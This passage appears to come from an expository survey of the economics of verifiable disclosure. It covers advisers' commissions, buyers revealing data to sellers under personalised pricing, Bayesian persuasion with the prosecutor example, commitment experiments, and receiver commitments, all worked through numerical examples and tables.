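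The right limit differs between firms and depends on what the government wants. When firms disclose less, outside shareholders lose more in trades against speculators, so they demand a larger stake in return for their money. A government that cared only about total surplus would ignore this loss because speculators gain the same amount. One that wanted to protect small shareholders would require full disclosure and accept lower investment.

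Edmans and colleagues cite a survey in which 78% of executives said they would sacrifice long-term value to meet earnings targets. They also cite evidence that firms that issue quarterly earnings forecasts spend less on research. This does not show that forecasting reduces research spending, because firms with fewer research opportunities may be more willing to issue forecasts.

### Revealing an adviser's motives

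Regulators often require advisers to reveal their commissions so that clients can judge the advice accordingly. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) shows that this requirement can lead advisers to disclose less about the product itself.

Suppose a client is considering a fund without knowing whether it pays the adviser a commission of 10 or 1. The adviser's evidence about the fund is equally likely to be good or bad, whatever the commission. The client buys with probability 70% after good evidence, 30% after bad evidence and 60% if silence reveals nothing. The adviser chooses a disclosure rule in advance and keeps to it, perhaps to protect a reputation with regular clients.

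If the client knows the commission, the adviser earns the most by hiding all the evidence, because revealing it would reduce the average chance of a sale from 60% to 50%. If the commission is secret, the adviser can reveal good news about high-commission funds and bad news about low-commission funds. The adviser is then silent about good and bad funds equally often, so a client who sees no evidence still buys with a probability of 60%. The adviser earns 3.475 on average, compared with 3.30 from hiding everything. The client sees evidence half of the time, but would see none if the adviser had to reveal the commission.

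The result depends on bad news reducing sales by more than good news increases them, as in this example. When good news has the larger effect, revealing the commission leads to more disclosure. It also does so if the adviser can't commit to a rule, because clients who know the adviser's motives can apply the reasoning behind unraveling.

Revealing motives can also discourage advisers from gathering evidence. Onuchic considers the case where good and bad news affect sales equally, so disclosure changes which products clients buy but not how many. An adviser whose motives are secret will pay for evidence to steer clients towards products with higher commissions. If every client knows the adviser's commission, the adviser can't do this and so buys no evidence. This holds even without commitment, provided clients can see how much evidence the adviser has acquired.

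### Comparing the remedies

When an agent chooses between the safe and risky projects, a duty to disclose works as well as independent release, in which an auditor publishes outcomes whether they are good or bad. The two remedies differ when the agent can avoid learning the facts. A manager under a duty to disclose might stop measuring results. This does no harm if the results serve only to set the share price and the manager has some stake in the real outcome, because that stake then leads her to choose the better project. But it is a serious drawback if customers need the facts to decide what to buy, as with product risks. Independent testing avoids this problem, although someone must decide which tests are worth their cost. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the state would struggle to regulate firms' testing decisions because it can't see what a test would cost each firm.

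Balanced access is useful in elections, where voters cannot write a contract with the incumbent. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that a free press can help provide it. However, a press that uncovered only failures would make politicians too cautious.

A cap on disclosure makes sense when good results are easy to prove but achieving them sacrifices something more valuable that is hard to prove. This argument does not apply to a drug company's safety tests, because a cap would hide facts that patients need.

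Paying managers according to the eventual outcome would remove the temptation to gamble or neglect investment. But managers need some of their pay before that outcome is known. Shareholders who wanted to sell before then would also have a reason to change the contract to reward the manager for disclosing good news and raising the share price.

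## Buyers who reveal information to sellers with market power

In most of the sales described so far, the seller held the private information and competing buyers paid what they expected the product to be worth. In this section, the buyer holds the private information and the seller sets the price. For example, a shopper may decide whether to let an online shop see her browsing history. She is the sender, her type is the most she would pay, and the shop is the receiver. Basing each customer's price on data about that customer is called personalised pricing.

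If this buyer proves that she would pay exactly 30, a seller with no rivals will charge her 30, and she gains nothing from the purchase. She would like to pass for someone who would pay less, but she can't do that with hard evidence. Unraveling, in which each buyer proves her value so that the seller doesn't assume a higher one, depends on how the receiver treats senders who all send the same message. When sellers disclose to competing buyers, the buyers pay a group's average value, so the best sellers in a mixed group receive less than their products are worth and want to leave it. A seller with market power may instead do best by charging a group of buyers the lowest value in it. Then no buyer in the group pays more than the product is worth to her, so none gains by proving her exact value.

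### Sorting into ranges

*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2020) gives an example in which a buyer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the product costs nothing to make. Without disclosure, a share 1 − p of buyers purchase at price p, so the seller maximizes its profit, p(1 − p), by charging 1/2. The seller then earns 1/4 per potential buyer, and buyers gain 1/8 on average. Another 1/8 is lost because half of the potential buyers go without the product, even though supplying it costs nothing.

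With rich evidence, a buyer can prove that her value lies in a certain range. In one equilibrium, buyers with values between 1/2 and 1 prove only that, those between 1/4 and 1/2 prove only that, and so on, with each range half as wide as the one above. When the seller knows that a value lies between a and 2a, a price p in that range earns

p(2a − p)/a,

which falls as p rises above a. The seller therefore charges a and everyone buys. If the top of a range were more than twice the bottom, the best price would be half of the top value, and some buyers would again go without.

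Half of all buyers are in the top range. They pay 1/2 and gain 1/4 on average, which contributes 1/8 to the buyers' total. The next range has half as many buyers, who each gain half as much, so it contributes a quarter of that amount. The seller's earnings shrink at the same rate:

Buyers: 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/128 + … = 1/6

Seller: 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

Together these come to 1/2, the average value of the product, so no surplus is lost. Buyers with values above 1/2 pay the same as before, and almost everyone with a value below 1/2 is better off. The seller still gets two thirds of the 1/8 that was previously lost.

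A buyer with a value of 0.6 would like the discount for the range from 1/4 to 1/2, but she cannot prove something false. She could make a true statement such as "between 0.4 and 0.7", but the seller, who does not expect it, would assume she has the highest value it allows and charge 0.7. A buyer with a value of 0.3, who now pays 0.25, would pay 0.3 if she proved her value exactly. Buyers therefore disclose only their range, because of the same scepticism that forces sellers of good products to disclose everything.

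No other set of ranges gives buyers a higher average gain in this example. Suppose the top range runs from λ to 1, where λ must be at least 1/2 for everyone in it to buy. The rest of the market is then a smaller copy of the whole, so the lowest possible average price, P, satisfies

P = λ(1 − λ) + λ²P, so P = λ/(1 + λ).

This is smallest when λ is 1/2, which gives an average price of 1/3 and leaves buyers with 1/6.

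For other distributions, making the top range as wide as possible may not be best for buyers on average. In an example adapted from Ali and colleagues, 29 buyers would pay 10, 21 would pay 20 and ten would pay 30. The seller's best single price is 20. If the buyers at 20 and 30 form one group, they pay 20, the others pay 10, and buyers gain 100 in total. If the buyers at 30 are separated from the rest, they pay 30, the others pay 10, and buyers gain 210. A buyer who did not yet know her value would prefer this second grouping, but the ten buyers at 30 each lose the 10 they would have gained at the single price.

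### All-or-nothing disclosure

Privacy controls often give people a cruder choice between allowing tracking and refusing it. Ali and colleagues model this as "simple evidence", meaning a buyer either proves her exact value or stays silent, and find that it never helps any buyer who faces a monopolist. The seller charges a buyer who proves her value that full amount, so every buyer whose value is above the price for silent buyers stays silent. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the seller charged silent buyers 0.4, it would earn at most 0.24 from them. Charging 0.5 would earn 0.25, because all buyers with values above 0.5 are also silent. The same reasoning applies to any price below 0.5, so the seller never charges silent buyers less than that.

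But the price for silent buyers can rise to 1 if the seller assumes they all have the highest possible value. Silence then gains buyers nothing, so they may as well reveal their values, and the seller gets the whole surplus of 1/2. In a milder equilibrium, only buyers with values below 1/2 reveal them. They all buy, but the seller captures all the surplus from these extra sales and earns 3/8, while buyers as a group still get 1/8.

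Simple evidence does help when sellers compete. In a version of Ali and colleagues' example, two shops stand at opposite ends of a two-mile street, with shoppers spread evenly along it. Each shopper needs one item, which costs the shops nothing to supply, and travel costs her $1 per mile. Without disclosure, both shops charge $2, so a shopper a quarter of a mile from one of them spends $2.25, including travel.

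If she reveals her address only to the far shop, that shop cuts its price to zero to try to attract her. The near shop infers from her silence that she lives within half a mile. Its best price against a free product is $1, so she spends $1.25 including travel. If she had also told the near shop where she lives, it would have charged her $1.50 instead of $1. Shoppers in the middle half of the street reveal their addresses to both shops. A shopper three quarters of a mile from the near shop pays $0.50 there, because the far shop offers her the product for free. Average spending, including travel, falls from $2.50 to $1.25.

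Every shopper was already using the nearer shop, so the whole gain comes out of the shops' profits, whereas with the monopolist it came from additional sales. Ali and colleagues extend the result to more than two sellers and to a broad class of symmetric distributions, and find that every shopper benefits. However, shoppers must be able to inform one shop and not the other. For example, if more shoppers live near the middle of the street, competition keeps the price below $2 without any disclosure. A shopper who lived next door to a shop would lose if both shops knew her address, because the near one would charge her $2.

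### Buyers whom the price excludes

A monopolist's customers can gain from disclosure without hurting one another only if the original price is too high for some of them. *Hard Evidence and Welfare in Adverse Selection Environments* (Pram, 2017) illustrates this with a cinema. Suppose that 50 non-students would pay up to 10 for a ticket and 50 would pay up to 11, while ten students would pay up to 8 and ten up to 9. The most profitable single price is 10, so no student goes. If students can show a card, the cinema charges them 8, and those who would have paid 9 gain 1 each.

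The other customers still pay 10. Students were not buying at that price, so they did not affect whether the cinema preferred 10 or 11. With 30 students instead of 20, the cinema's best single price would be 8, because a higher price would lose too many sales. If all the students then showed their cards, the cinema would raise the price for everyone else to 10.

*Disclosure, welfare and adverse selection* (Pram, 2021) shows that an equilibrium that helps some buyers and hurts none exists if and only if the seller's best offer without evidence excludes a group of buyers with whom trade would be worthwhile. The condition also applies when buyers' types affect the seller's costs, as in insurance.

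*Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions* (Glode, Opp and Zhang, 2018) reaches a stronger conclusion for a buyer who chooses what her messages will mean before she learns her value. If some worthwhile trades would fail without disclosure, she always chooses to disclose partially, and every worthwhile trade then takes place. If her plan still excluded some values at which trade was worthwhile, she could add a message that identified only those values. The seller would offer a lower price in response to that message, and the price at her other possible values would stay the same, as it did for the cinema's other customers. She would never choose full disclosure, because it would leave her with no gain from the trade.

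In one example, the buyer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2, and the product is worth 0.5 to the seller. Without disclosure, the seller charges 1.25 and the trade fails a quarter of the time. If each message must cover a single range, the buyer does best by revealing only whether her value is above or below 1.25. The seller then charges 1.25 if it is above and 1 if it is below, and the trade always takes place. Total surplus rises by 19%, from 0.844 to 1. The buyer's surplus grows from 0.281 to 0.313 and the seller's from 0.563 to 0.688, so the seller, who sets the price, gets four fifths of the gain.

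If the product is worth 1.25 to the seller, the buyer has to reveal more. The seller loses little when a buyer with a value just above 1.25 walks away, so the seller is more willing to risk that by charging a higher price. To prevent the higher price, the buyer discloses narrower and narrower ranges for her value as it approaches 1.25. Total surplus rises by a third.

Glode and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning may help explain why credit ratings are coarse. A company that issues bonds knows more about them than investors do, but large investors can influence the price. Rating agencies use a limited number of grades when the issuer pays, while at least one gives continuous scores to investors who subscribe.

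### How buyers and sellers can divide the gains

A third party with data on buyers could also decide what the seller learns. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, work out every result that a monopolist's information about its customers could produce. Buyers cannot lose, because they can refuse to buy. The seller can't earn less than the best single price would bring, because it can ignore what it learns. Together they cannot gain more than efficient trade would create. Bergemann and colleagues prove that some way of grouping buyers achieves any division within these limits. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the possibilities include:

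| What the seller learns | Buyers gain | Seller earns | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Every buyer's exact value | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Exact values below 1/2 only | 1/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Ranges, each half as wide as the one above | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| The grouping that is best for buyers | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| The grouping that wastes the most | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Dividing buyers into groups could give them the whole benefit of efficient trade. Suppose that 50 buyers would pay up to 10 and another 50 would pay up to 30. The seller's best single price is 30, which earns 1,500 and leaves buyers with no surplus. A platform that knows what each buyer would pay could put all the buyers at 10 in a discount group with 25 of those at 30. The seller earns 750 from this group whether it charges 10 or 30, so it is willing to charge 10. The remaining 25 buyers pay 30. The seller still earns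 1,500 in total, and buyers gain 500, the full value of the additional sales.

The platform must pick at random which of the buyers at 30 receive the discount. If buyers chose their own messages, they would all want to be in the discount group, and the seller would stop offering it a discount. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) shows that buyers gain nothing from voluntary disclosure in such a market with only two values, but that if values vary continuously and buyers can prove any true statement, voluntary disclosure can come arbitrarily close to every division that Bergemann and colleagues found.

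Statements with gaps make this possible. One can cut the part of the scale near 0.6 into thin slices and assign alternate slices to different groups, instead of drawing lots among the buyers there. A buyer cannot claim to belong to a group that excludes her slice. The limit of 1/6 for buyers therefore applies only if each statement must cover a single range. But few shoppers could prove that their value lies in one of a thousand scattered slices, so 1/6 is the more realistic guide. In one of Glode and colleagues' examples, letting a single message combine separate ranges raised the buyer's gain by only about 1%.

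Buyers can also benefit from knowing less about their own values. Suppose each buyer in the two-value market has only a hunch about whether the product is worth 10 or 30 to her, and the hunch is right five times in six. She expects a value of about 26.67 if her hunch is 30 and 13.33 if it is 10. The seller earns 13.33 per buyer whether it charges 26.67 and sells to half of them or charges 13.33 and sells to all. At the lower price, buyers gain 6.67 on average, and the seller earns less than the 15 it would get from fully informed buyers. Kartik and Zhong (2025), in *Lemonade from Lemons*, show that buyers can do even better if the seller knows something about their values that they do not. In some equilibria they get the entire surplus, because they would treat a higher price as bad news about the product and refuse to buy.

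### Sellers who promise not to personalise prices

Disclosure may also help a shop find the right product for a customer. *Online Privacy and Information Disclosure by Consumers* (Ichihashi 2019) models a shop that recommends one of its products to a customer who can't examine them all. Before she knows how much she would value each product, the customer decides how much the shop may learn about her tastes. Suppose the shop has two books, and for each one she would pay up to 10 with probability 1/2, 16 with probability 1/4 and 20 with probability 1/4.

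If the shop always recommends the book the buyer prefers, that book is worth at least 16 to her three times in four. The shop does best by charging 16, which earns it 12 on average and leaves her an average gain of 1.75. If she reveals less, so that the shop identifies her preferred book only three times in four, the chance that the recommended book is worth at least 16 falls to 5/8. A price of 16 would then earn only 10 on average, no more than a price of 10 would, so the shop is willing to charge 10. She sometimes gets the wrong book, but her average gain rises to about 5.1.

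Now suppose the shop promises to set its prices before it sees any data. Revealing more can no longer raise the price she pays, so she reveals which book she prefers. The shop expects this and sets the price at 16. It earns 12 instead of 10, while her gain falls from 5.1 to 1.75. Ichihashi shows more generally that the promise helps the seller and hurts the customer. In a market with many customers, this resembles overgrazing on common land. Each customer reveals more to get a better recommendation, ignoring that widespread disclosure encourages the shop to raise prices for everyone. Limiting how much the shop could learn would help customers.

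Ichihashi offers this as a reason why personalised prices seemed rare online. He cites a 2017 study of about 2,000 shopping sites, which concluded that they did not base prices on personal data. The finding does not confirm the model, because shops may also have avoided personalised prices for fear of angering customers. The result also depends on the shop needing the customer's help to choose a product. If there is only one product, buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers can prove only whether their value is above 1/2, then both the shop and its buyers prefer personalised prices.

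### What buyers need in practice

Even when buyers have rich evidence about their values, there is an equilibrium in which every buyer proves her exact value and gains nothing, and individual buyers cannot choose the equilibrium. Glode and colleagues apply two tests to the case where the buyer already knows her value before deciding what to disclose. One rejects an equilibrium if another would help some buyers and hurt none, and the other resembles neologism-proofness. Both tests rule out full disclosure and any equilibrium in which worthwhile trades fail to happen.

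Neither test guarantees that buyers benefit on average. In the example with values between 1 and 2, buyers might reveal only whether their value is above 1.5. They then pay 1.5 or 1 and gain 0.25 on average, less than the 0.281 they would get with no disclosure. This equilibrium survives because no alternative helps some buyers without hurting others. Buyers above 1.5 would rather pay 1.25, but the seller would offer that price only if buyers between 1.25 and 1.5 joined their group, and those buyers already pay 1. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang find that letting insurance applicants disclose evidence of their risk to a monopoly insurer can also leave them better or worse off on average, depending on the equilibrium.

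Pram proposes that a public authority limit what buyers can prove. In the market with values between 0 and 1, it could issue a card that shows only that the holder's value is below 1/2. If everyone eligible uses the card, the seller charges cardholders 1/4 and everyone else 1/2. Buyers' average surplus is then 5/32 and the seller earns 5/16, so the card gives each side three quarters of the improvement that the full set of ranges would bring. The seller cannot demand proof of a buyer's exact value because no such proof exists. It also cannot profitably charge people without a card more than 1/2, so no buyer is worse off.

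Real cards certify age or student status, which only roughly indicate what someone would pay. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman suggest that an intermediary could verify that a customer's income, age or address falls within a range without passing on the details. In their equilibrium with ranges, buyers who have no evidence still pay 1/2, so they lose nothing, unlike the uninformed sellers in the earlier model.

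Even a small dislike of sharing data can eliminate the discounts that a monopolist offers. Suppose a buyer loses privacy worth 0.01 to her when she proves that her value lies in a certain range. A buyer with a value of 0.255 would gain only 0.005 from buying at 0.25, so she no longer discloses. The seller then knows that everyone who proves the range from 1/4 to 1/2 has a value of at least 0.26, and raises the price to 0.26. Buyers with values just above 0.26 then stop disclosing too, and this continues until nobody discloses. A seller could prevent this by committing to the discount in advance, as a cinema does when it posts a student price. Disclosure is more robust under competition, because every shopper on the two-mile street gains from it and would accept a small enough loss of privacy.

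All these benefits depend on the buyer controlling what the seller learns. If a shop can already infer from her past purchases, or from data about similar customers, that she would pay 0.3, it will charge her 0.3 even if she proves only that her value is between 1/4 and 1/2.

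## What commitment to a disclosure rule changes

A sender can commit to a disclosure rule before it learns the facts, just as a shop can promise to set its prices before it sees any customer data. Verifiability limits which messages each type of sender can send, whereas commitment removes the sender's choice among those messages after it learns the facts.

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009) worked out how much a sender can gain by fully committing to a disclosure rule when the receiver knows the rule and draws the right conclusions from it. Their sender can choose to stay partly ignorant but must report everything he learns. A firm that runs a public taste test against a rival is in this position. A rating agency that knows a lot about a bond but has committed to publishing only a coarse grade is in an equivalent position, because investors end up with the same information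 as if the agency had learned only the grade.

### The prosecutor's investigation

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She and the prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full results.

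Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. A perfect investigation would produce 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get more with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent. If she preferred to acquit at even odds, the prosecutor could design the investigation to incriminate only 29 innocent defendants and still get 59 convictions.

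The judge reaches the right verdict for 30 guilty defendants and 40 innocent ones, as many as she would get right by acquitting everyone without an investigation.

| What the prosecutor can do | Convictions per 100 defendants | Wrongful convictions | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make claims that nobody can check | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Learn the truth, then prove it or stay silent | 30 | 0 | 100% |
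| Commit to an investigation | 60 | 30 | 70% |

With cheap talk, the prosecutor would make whichever claim was most likely to secure a conviction, whether or not it was true, so the judge ignores him and acquits everyone. With verifiable information and no commitment, he proves guilt whenever he can, and she correctly takes silence to mean innocence. Commitment therefore gives the judge more information than cheap talk does, but less than she gets when information is verifiable and he cannot commit. The information she gains relative to cheap talk does not make her better off, because it leaves her only just willing to convict.

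A higher standard of proof reduces the harm to innocent people. If the judge had to be 90% sure of guilt, the prosecutor's best investigation would incriminate the 30 guilty defendants and only about 3.3 innocent ones. But if the judge sets that standard because she considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, she still gains nothing by her own measure, because the 3.3 wrongful convictions are as bad to her as letting all 30 guilty defendants go.

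### Finding the best scheme

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems with a graph of the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief. For the prosecutor, the payoff is 0 if the judge's belief in guilt is below one half and 1 if it is one half or more. A signalling scheme splits the prior belief into several posterior beliefs. The average of these posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the prior, because a rational receiver's beliefs are right on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so for any split that averages to the prior, there is a scheme that produces it.

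If a scheme leads to two posterior beliefs, the sender's average payoff lies on the straight line between the corresponding points of the graph, directly above the prior. The best result is therefore the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never dips below the graph. Economists call this method concavification. For the prosecutor, the line runs from a payoff of 0 at a belief of 0 to a payoff of 1 at a belief of 0.5. Its height at 0.3 is 0.6, the conviction rate. The judge must hold the belief 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Bayes' rule then gives the investigation:

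Pr(incriminated | innocent) = Pr(innocent | incriminated) × Pr(incriminated) / Pr(innocent) = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7,

or 30 innocent defendants out of 70.

The shape of the graph also shows what the sender wants to reveal. If it curves upwards, full disclosure is best, and if it curves downwards, revealing nothing is best. If it is a straight line, all schemes earn the same. The graph is a straight line for sellers who face competing buyers, because the price equals expected quality. In the earlier market where proof cost 0.1, a seller who could commit to silence before learning the quality would therefore save the average of 0.08 that sellers spend on proof. Commitment would not help the owner of a mine that costs 0.5 to open, because voluntary disclosure already produces the right amount of proof there.

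In these markets the seller receives the whole surplus, so what is best for the seller is also best for society. The prosecutor's interests differ from the judge's, and his best scheme gives her no benefit. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the same method can find the best scheme for society if the graph shows total welfare instead of the sender's payoff.

### Commitment in the laboratory

Fréchette and colleagues tested these predictions with 384 students at New York University. A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. The sender first announces a scheme, which the receiver sees. The message follows that scheme with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the treatment. Otherwise it follows a revised rule that the sender chooses in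 private after seeing the ball. In half the treatments, the sender can call a ball either colour, while in the others the sender can either prove the true colour or send a blank message.

If the sender is fully committed to a disclosure rule and can lie, the best rule is to call every red ball and half of the blue balls red. The receiver then guesses red two times in three. If messages are verifiable, the sender can get the same result by sending a blank for every red ball and half of the blue ones, and proving that the rest are blue. This rule hides good news, so a sender who could revise the message after drawing a red ball would prove that it was red.

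Under partial commitment, the sender must allow for these later temptations. Suppose messages are verifiable and the announced scheme applies 80% of the time. The sender will prove some red balls in the revision stage, so fewer blanks come from red balls. To keep blanks persuasive, the sender must announce a scheme that proves three quarters of the blue balls instead of half. If the scheme applies less than two thirds of the time, no announcement can make blanks persuasive, and the predicted outcome is full disclosure. When lying is possible, the limit is one half. Below that, the sender will call more than half of the blue balls red even after announcing complete honesty, so the receiver never guesses red.

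The table shows how informative the messages were in the last ten of 25 rounds. It reports the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess of a hypothetical receiver who always draws the right conclusion from the message.

| Chance that the announced scheme applies | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable messages, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable messages, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
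| Unverifiable messages, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable messages, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Between the lowest and highest levels of commitment, informativeness rose by 68% of the predicted amount when senders could lie. When messages were verifiable, so senders could not lie, it fell by only 26% of the predicted amount. Verifiability should have made no difference under full commitment, but verifiable messages were more than twice as informative as unverifiable ones.

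Many senders understood what commitment was for. When they had 80% commitment and could lie, their announced schemes had a correlation of 0.43 with the ball's colour, compared with 0.02 for their private revisions. With verifiable messages, the correlations were 0.83 for announced schemes and 0.99 for revisions. But Fréchette and colleagues identify a group they call commitment-blind, who announce the scheme they would use if they had no commitment at all. With 80% commitment and lying possible, senders called every ball red at both stages in about 30% of the observed strategies. With verifiable messages, they proved red balls and sent blanks for blue ones at both stages in 33%. The same mistake makes unverifiable messages useless and verifiable ones almost fully informative. A statistical model that allows for such senders and for random errors reproduces 70% to 80% of the gap between the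 two full-commitment treatments. The experiment cannot show whether these senders misunderstood commitment or misjudged their audience.

Receivers paid close attention to the announced scheme when it was binding and largely ignored it when it applied only 20% of the time. But they did not switch sharply from blue to red once red became the better guess. In a simpler version with 70 participants, Fréchette and colleagues found that receivers guessed red 57% of the time when the message made red at least as likely as blue, and 11% of the time when it did not. A sender facing such receivers should reveal more than the theory recommends. Fréchette and colleagues calculate that the best replies to actual receivers under full commitment would have produced correlations of 0.75 with verifiable messages and 0.60 with unverifiable ones. Senders with verifiable messages revealed about the right amount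 on average, while those who could lie revealed far less than was in their interest.

In another treatment, which resembles the higher standard of proof, Fréchette and colleagues changed the payoffs for 72 participants so that a receiver needed to be 75% sure before guessing red. The median sender's messages became more informative, with the correlation rising from 0.22 to 0.47. The difference was not statistically significant, although it grew with experience.

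A rule against false statements can help receivers even when the sender is fully committed, which the theory does not predict. But in the experiment, the computer enforced every announced scheme and showed it to the receiver. Outside the laboratory, a sender must find another way to make a commitment credible.

### Reaching the same payoff without commitment

Unraveling can sometimes replace a promise to report everything. Suppose the prosecutor publicly orders the investigation described above but sees the result in private and may withhold it. The judge treats silence as evidence that the result cleared the defendant, so the prosecutor shows her every incriminating result and again gets 60 convictions. This version, which Ali, Kleiner and Zhang attribute to Kamenica and Gentzkow's later work, still requires the judge to know which investigation the prosecutor ordered. *Bayesian Persuasion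 without Commitment* (2025) removes that requirement by letting the sender gather evidence in private and then choose what to show. The sender can still get the full-commitment payoff if he can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a response, such as acquittal, that the sender never prefers to the outcomes he is aiming for.

*Covert learning and disclosure* similarly finds that when senders can misreport only to a limited extent, making their claims more verifiable benefits them in much the same way as giving them more commitment. With two advisers, cross-checking their reports can also take the place of commitment. In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021) find an equilibrium in which an expert does as well as if he had committed to reporting truthfully.

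In all these cases the sender controls how much he finds out. A prosecutor who already knows whether the defendant is guilty has a harder problem. His best scheme incriminates three in seven innocent defendants, chosen at random, but once he knows a defendant is innocent, he would send the incriminating message every time. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, show when a sender who knows the facts and can make any true statement about them can still get the commitment payoff. They assume that every type of sender ranks the receiver's actions the same way. The sender then needs an optimal scheme that leads each type to one action for certain and leaves no type worse off than if it revealed everything. The prosecutor's scheme meets the second condition but not the first.

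Further details about the defendants can remove the need for chance. Suppose all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones were near the scene of the crime, and the prosecutor can prove this. When a defendant was near the scene, he says so and nothing more. The judge knows that half of such defendants are guilty, so she convicts all 60. The prosecutor cannot truthfully say the same about the other 40. Titova and Zhang prove that a scheme of this kind always exists if the receiver has two actions and types vary continuously. With a finite number of types, the sender's shortfall is smaller than the probability of a single borderline type.

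Unraveling need not occur here because the judge has only two choices. A prosecutor with conclusive proof gains nothing by presenting it if a weaker statement already secures a conviction. But the judge can bring about a better equilibrium by assuming the defendant is innocent whenever the prosecutor says only that he was "near the scene." The prosecutor will then prove guilt whenever he can, and the judge will always be right. The prosecutor can therefore do without commitment only if the judge accepts vague statements.

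### When commitment still pays

When the receiver has more than two actions, a sender may be unable to earn the commitment payoff. In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2022) give the example of a seller who knows a product's quality, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The buyer takes the product with an add-on if she expects a quality of at least 3/4, the product alone if she expects at least 1/2 but less than 3/4, and nothing otherwise. The seller earns 1 if she takes both and p if she takes only the product.

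If p is 0, the seller cares only about selling the bundle. He says "above 1/2" whenever it is true, and since the average quality in that range is 3/4, the buyer takes the bundle half of the time. Commitment could not improve on this. If p is 0.5, he does best by selling the product alone when quality is between 5/16 and 11/16. He makes the same statement for all higher qualities and for those between 1/4 and 5/16, and buyers who hear it take the bundle. He still needs no commitment, because even proving a quality of 11/16 would not sell the bundle.

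If p is 0.6, the product alone is more profitable, and the best scheme extends the middle group to a quality of about 0.83. This scheme requires a seller with a quality of 0.8 to sell only the product. Without commitment, he would instead prove the quality and sell the bundle, so the seller's best equilibrium ends the middle group at 3/4.

To see how this affects the buyer, suppose her gain is the quality minus 1/2 if she takes the product and twice the quality minus 5/4 if she takes the bundle. These payoffs are consistent with her choices above.

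| Disclosure when p is 0.6 | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scheme with commitment | 0.613 | 0.055 | 0.667 |
| Seller's best equilibrium without commitment | 0.609 | 0.077 | 0.686 |
| Full disclosure | 0.400 | 0.156 | 0.556 |

Without the ability to commit, the seller loses less than 1% of his profit, and the buyer's gain rises by about two fifths. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium. With these numbers, it is best for the buyer but worst for total surplus, because she refuses low-quality products that would have created more value than they cost to supply.

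Ali, Kleiner and Zhang study a different class of cases, in which the receiver can adjust the action so finely that no sender gains from full disclosure. The sender might be a monopolist's customer, or a president who can veto a committee's spending proposal and leave spending at zero. The committee wants to spend as much as possible, and the president's ideal level is equally likely to be 3 or 5. He prefers levels closer to his ideal, so he accepts anything up to 6 if his ideal is 3, and anything up to 10 if it is 5. If he proves his ideal, the committee proposes the highest level he will accept, which he likes no better than zero. If he stays silent, the committee does better to propose 6, which he will certainly accept, than 10, which he accepts only half the time. A president whose ideal is 5 then gets a proposal close to it, and one whose ideal is 3 gets 6 either way, so neither gains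 by proving his ideal.

In such settings, voluntary disclosure can come arbitrarily close to any pair of average payoffs that a committed sender could bring about. This result, from Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, requires that no type gains from revealing itself fully, that every message has a worst-case type in the sense described earlier, and that types vary continuously. It covers bad outcomes as well as good ones, so it does not guarantee the sender the commitment payoff.

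### Promises by the receiver

A receiver can make commitments too, as a college does when it promises to treat missing test scores in a certain way. But in many models of hard evidence, a receiver can't draw out more evidence by threatening to punish silence or promising to reward candour.

In the earlier market, half of the sellers know whether their product is worth 100 or 40, and the others cannot prove that they don't know. Suppose a receiver's loss is the square of the difference between what she pays a seller and the product's expected value. If she makes no commitment, she pays 100 for proof of a good product and, like the buyers in that market, 60 for silence. She then pays 20 too much to sellers hiding a bad product and 10 too little to uninformed sellers, for an average squared error of 150. If she committed to paying only 40 for silence, she would pay the right price for bad products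 but 30 too little to uninformed sellers, and the average squared error would rise to 450.

She could also get sellers to reveal bad products by paying more for proof of a 40 than for silence, but she would then pay the most for the worst products. She cannot pay less for that proof than for silence, because a seller can always hide it. Within that limit, she does best to pay 60 in both cases, which gives the same result as making no promise.

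Titova and Zhang cite two papers that give general conditions for this result. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, assume that every sender wants the highest reward. Whatever the receiver believes, a single reward must be best for her, and she must do worse the further the reward is from it. Senders must be able to present all their evidence, and if one type can pass for a second, and the second for a third, the first must be able to pass for the third. The result applies to equilibria in which senders tell the whole truth when they have nothing to gain by hiding it. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms With Evidence*, extend the idea to several senders whose private information is statistically independent, as might be the case when a manager divides a budget among departments.

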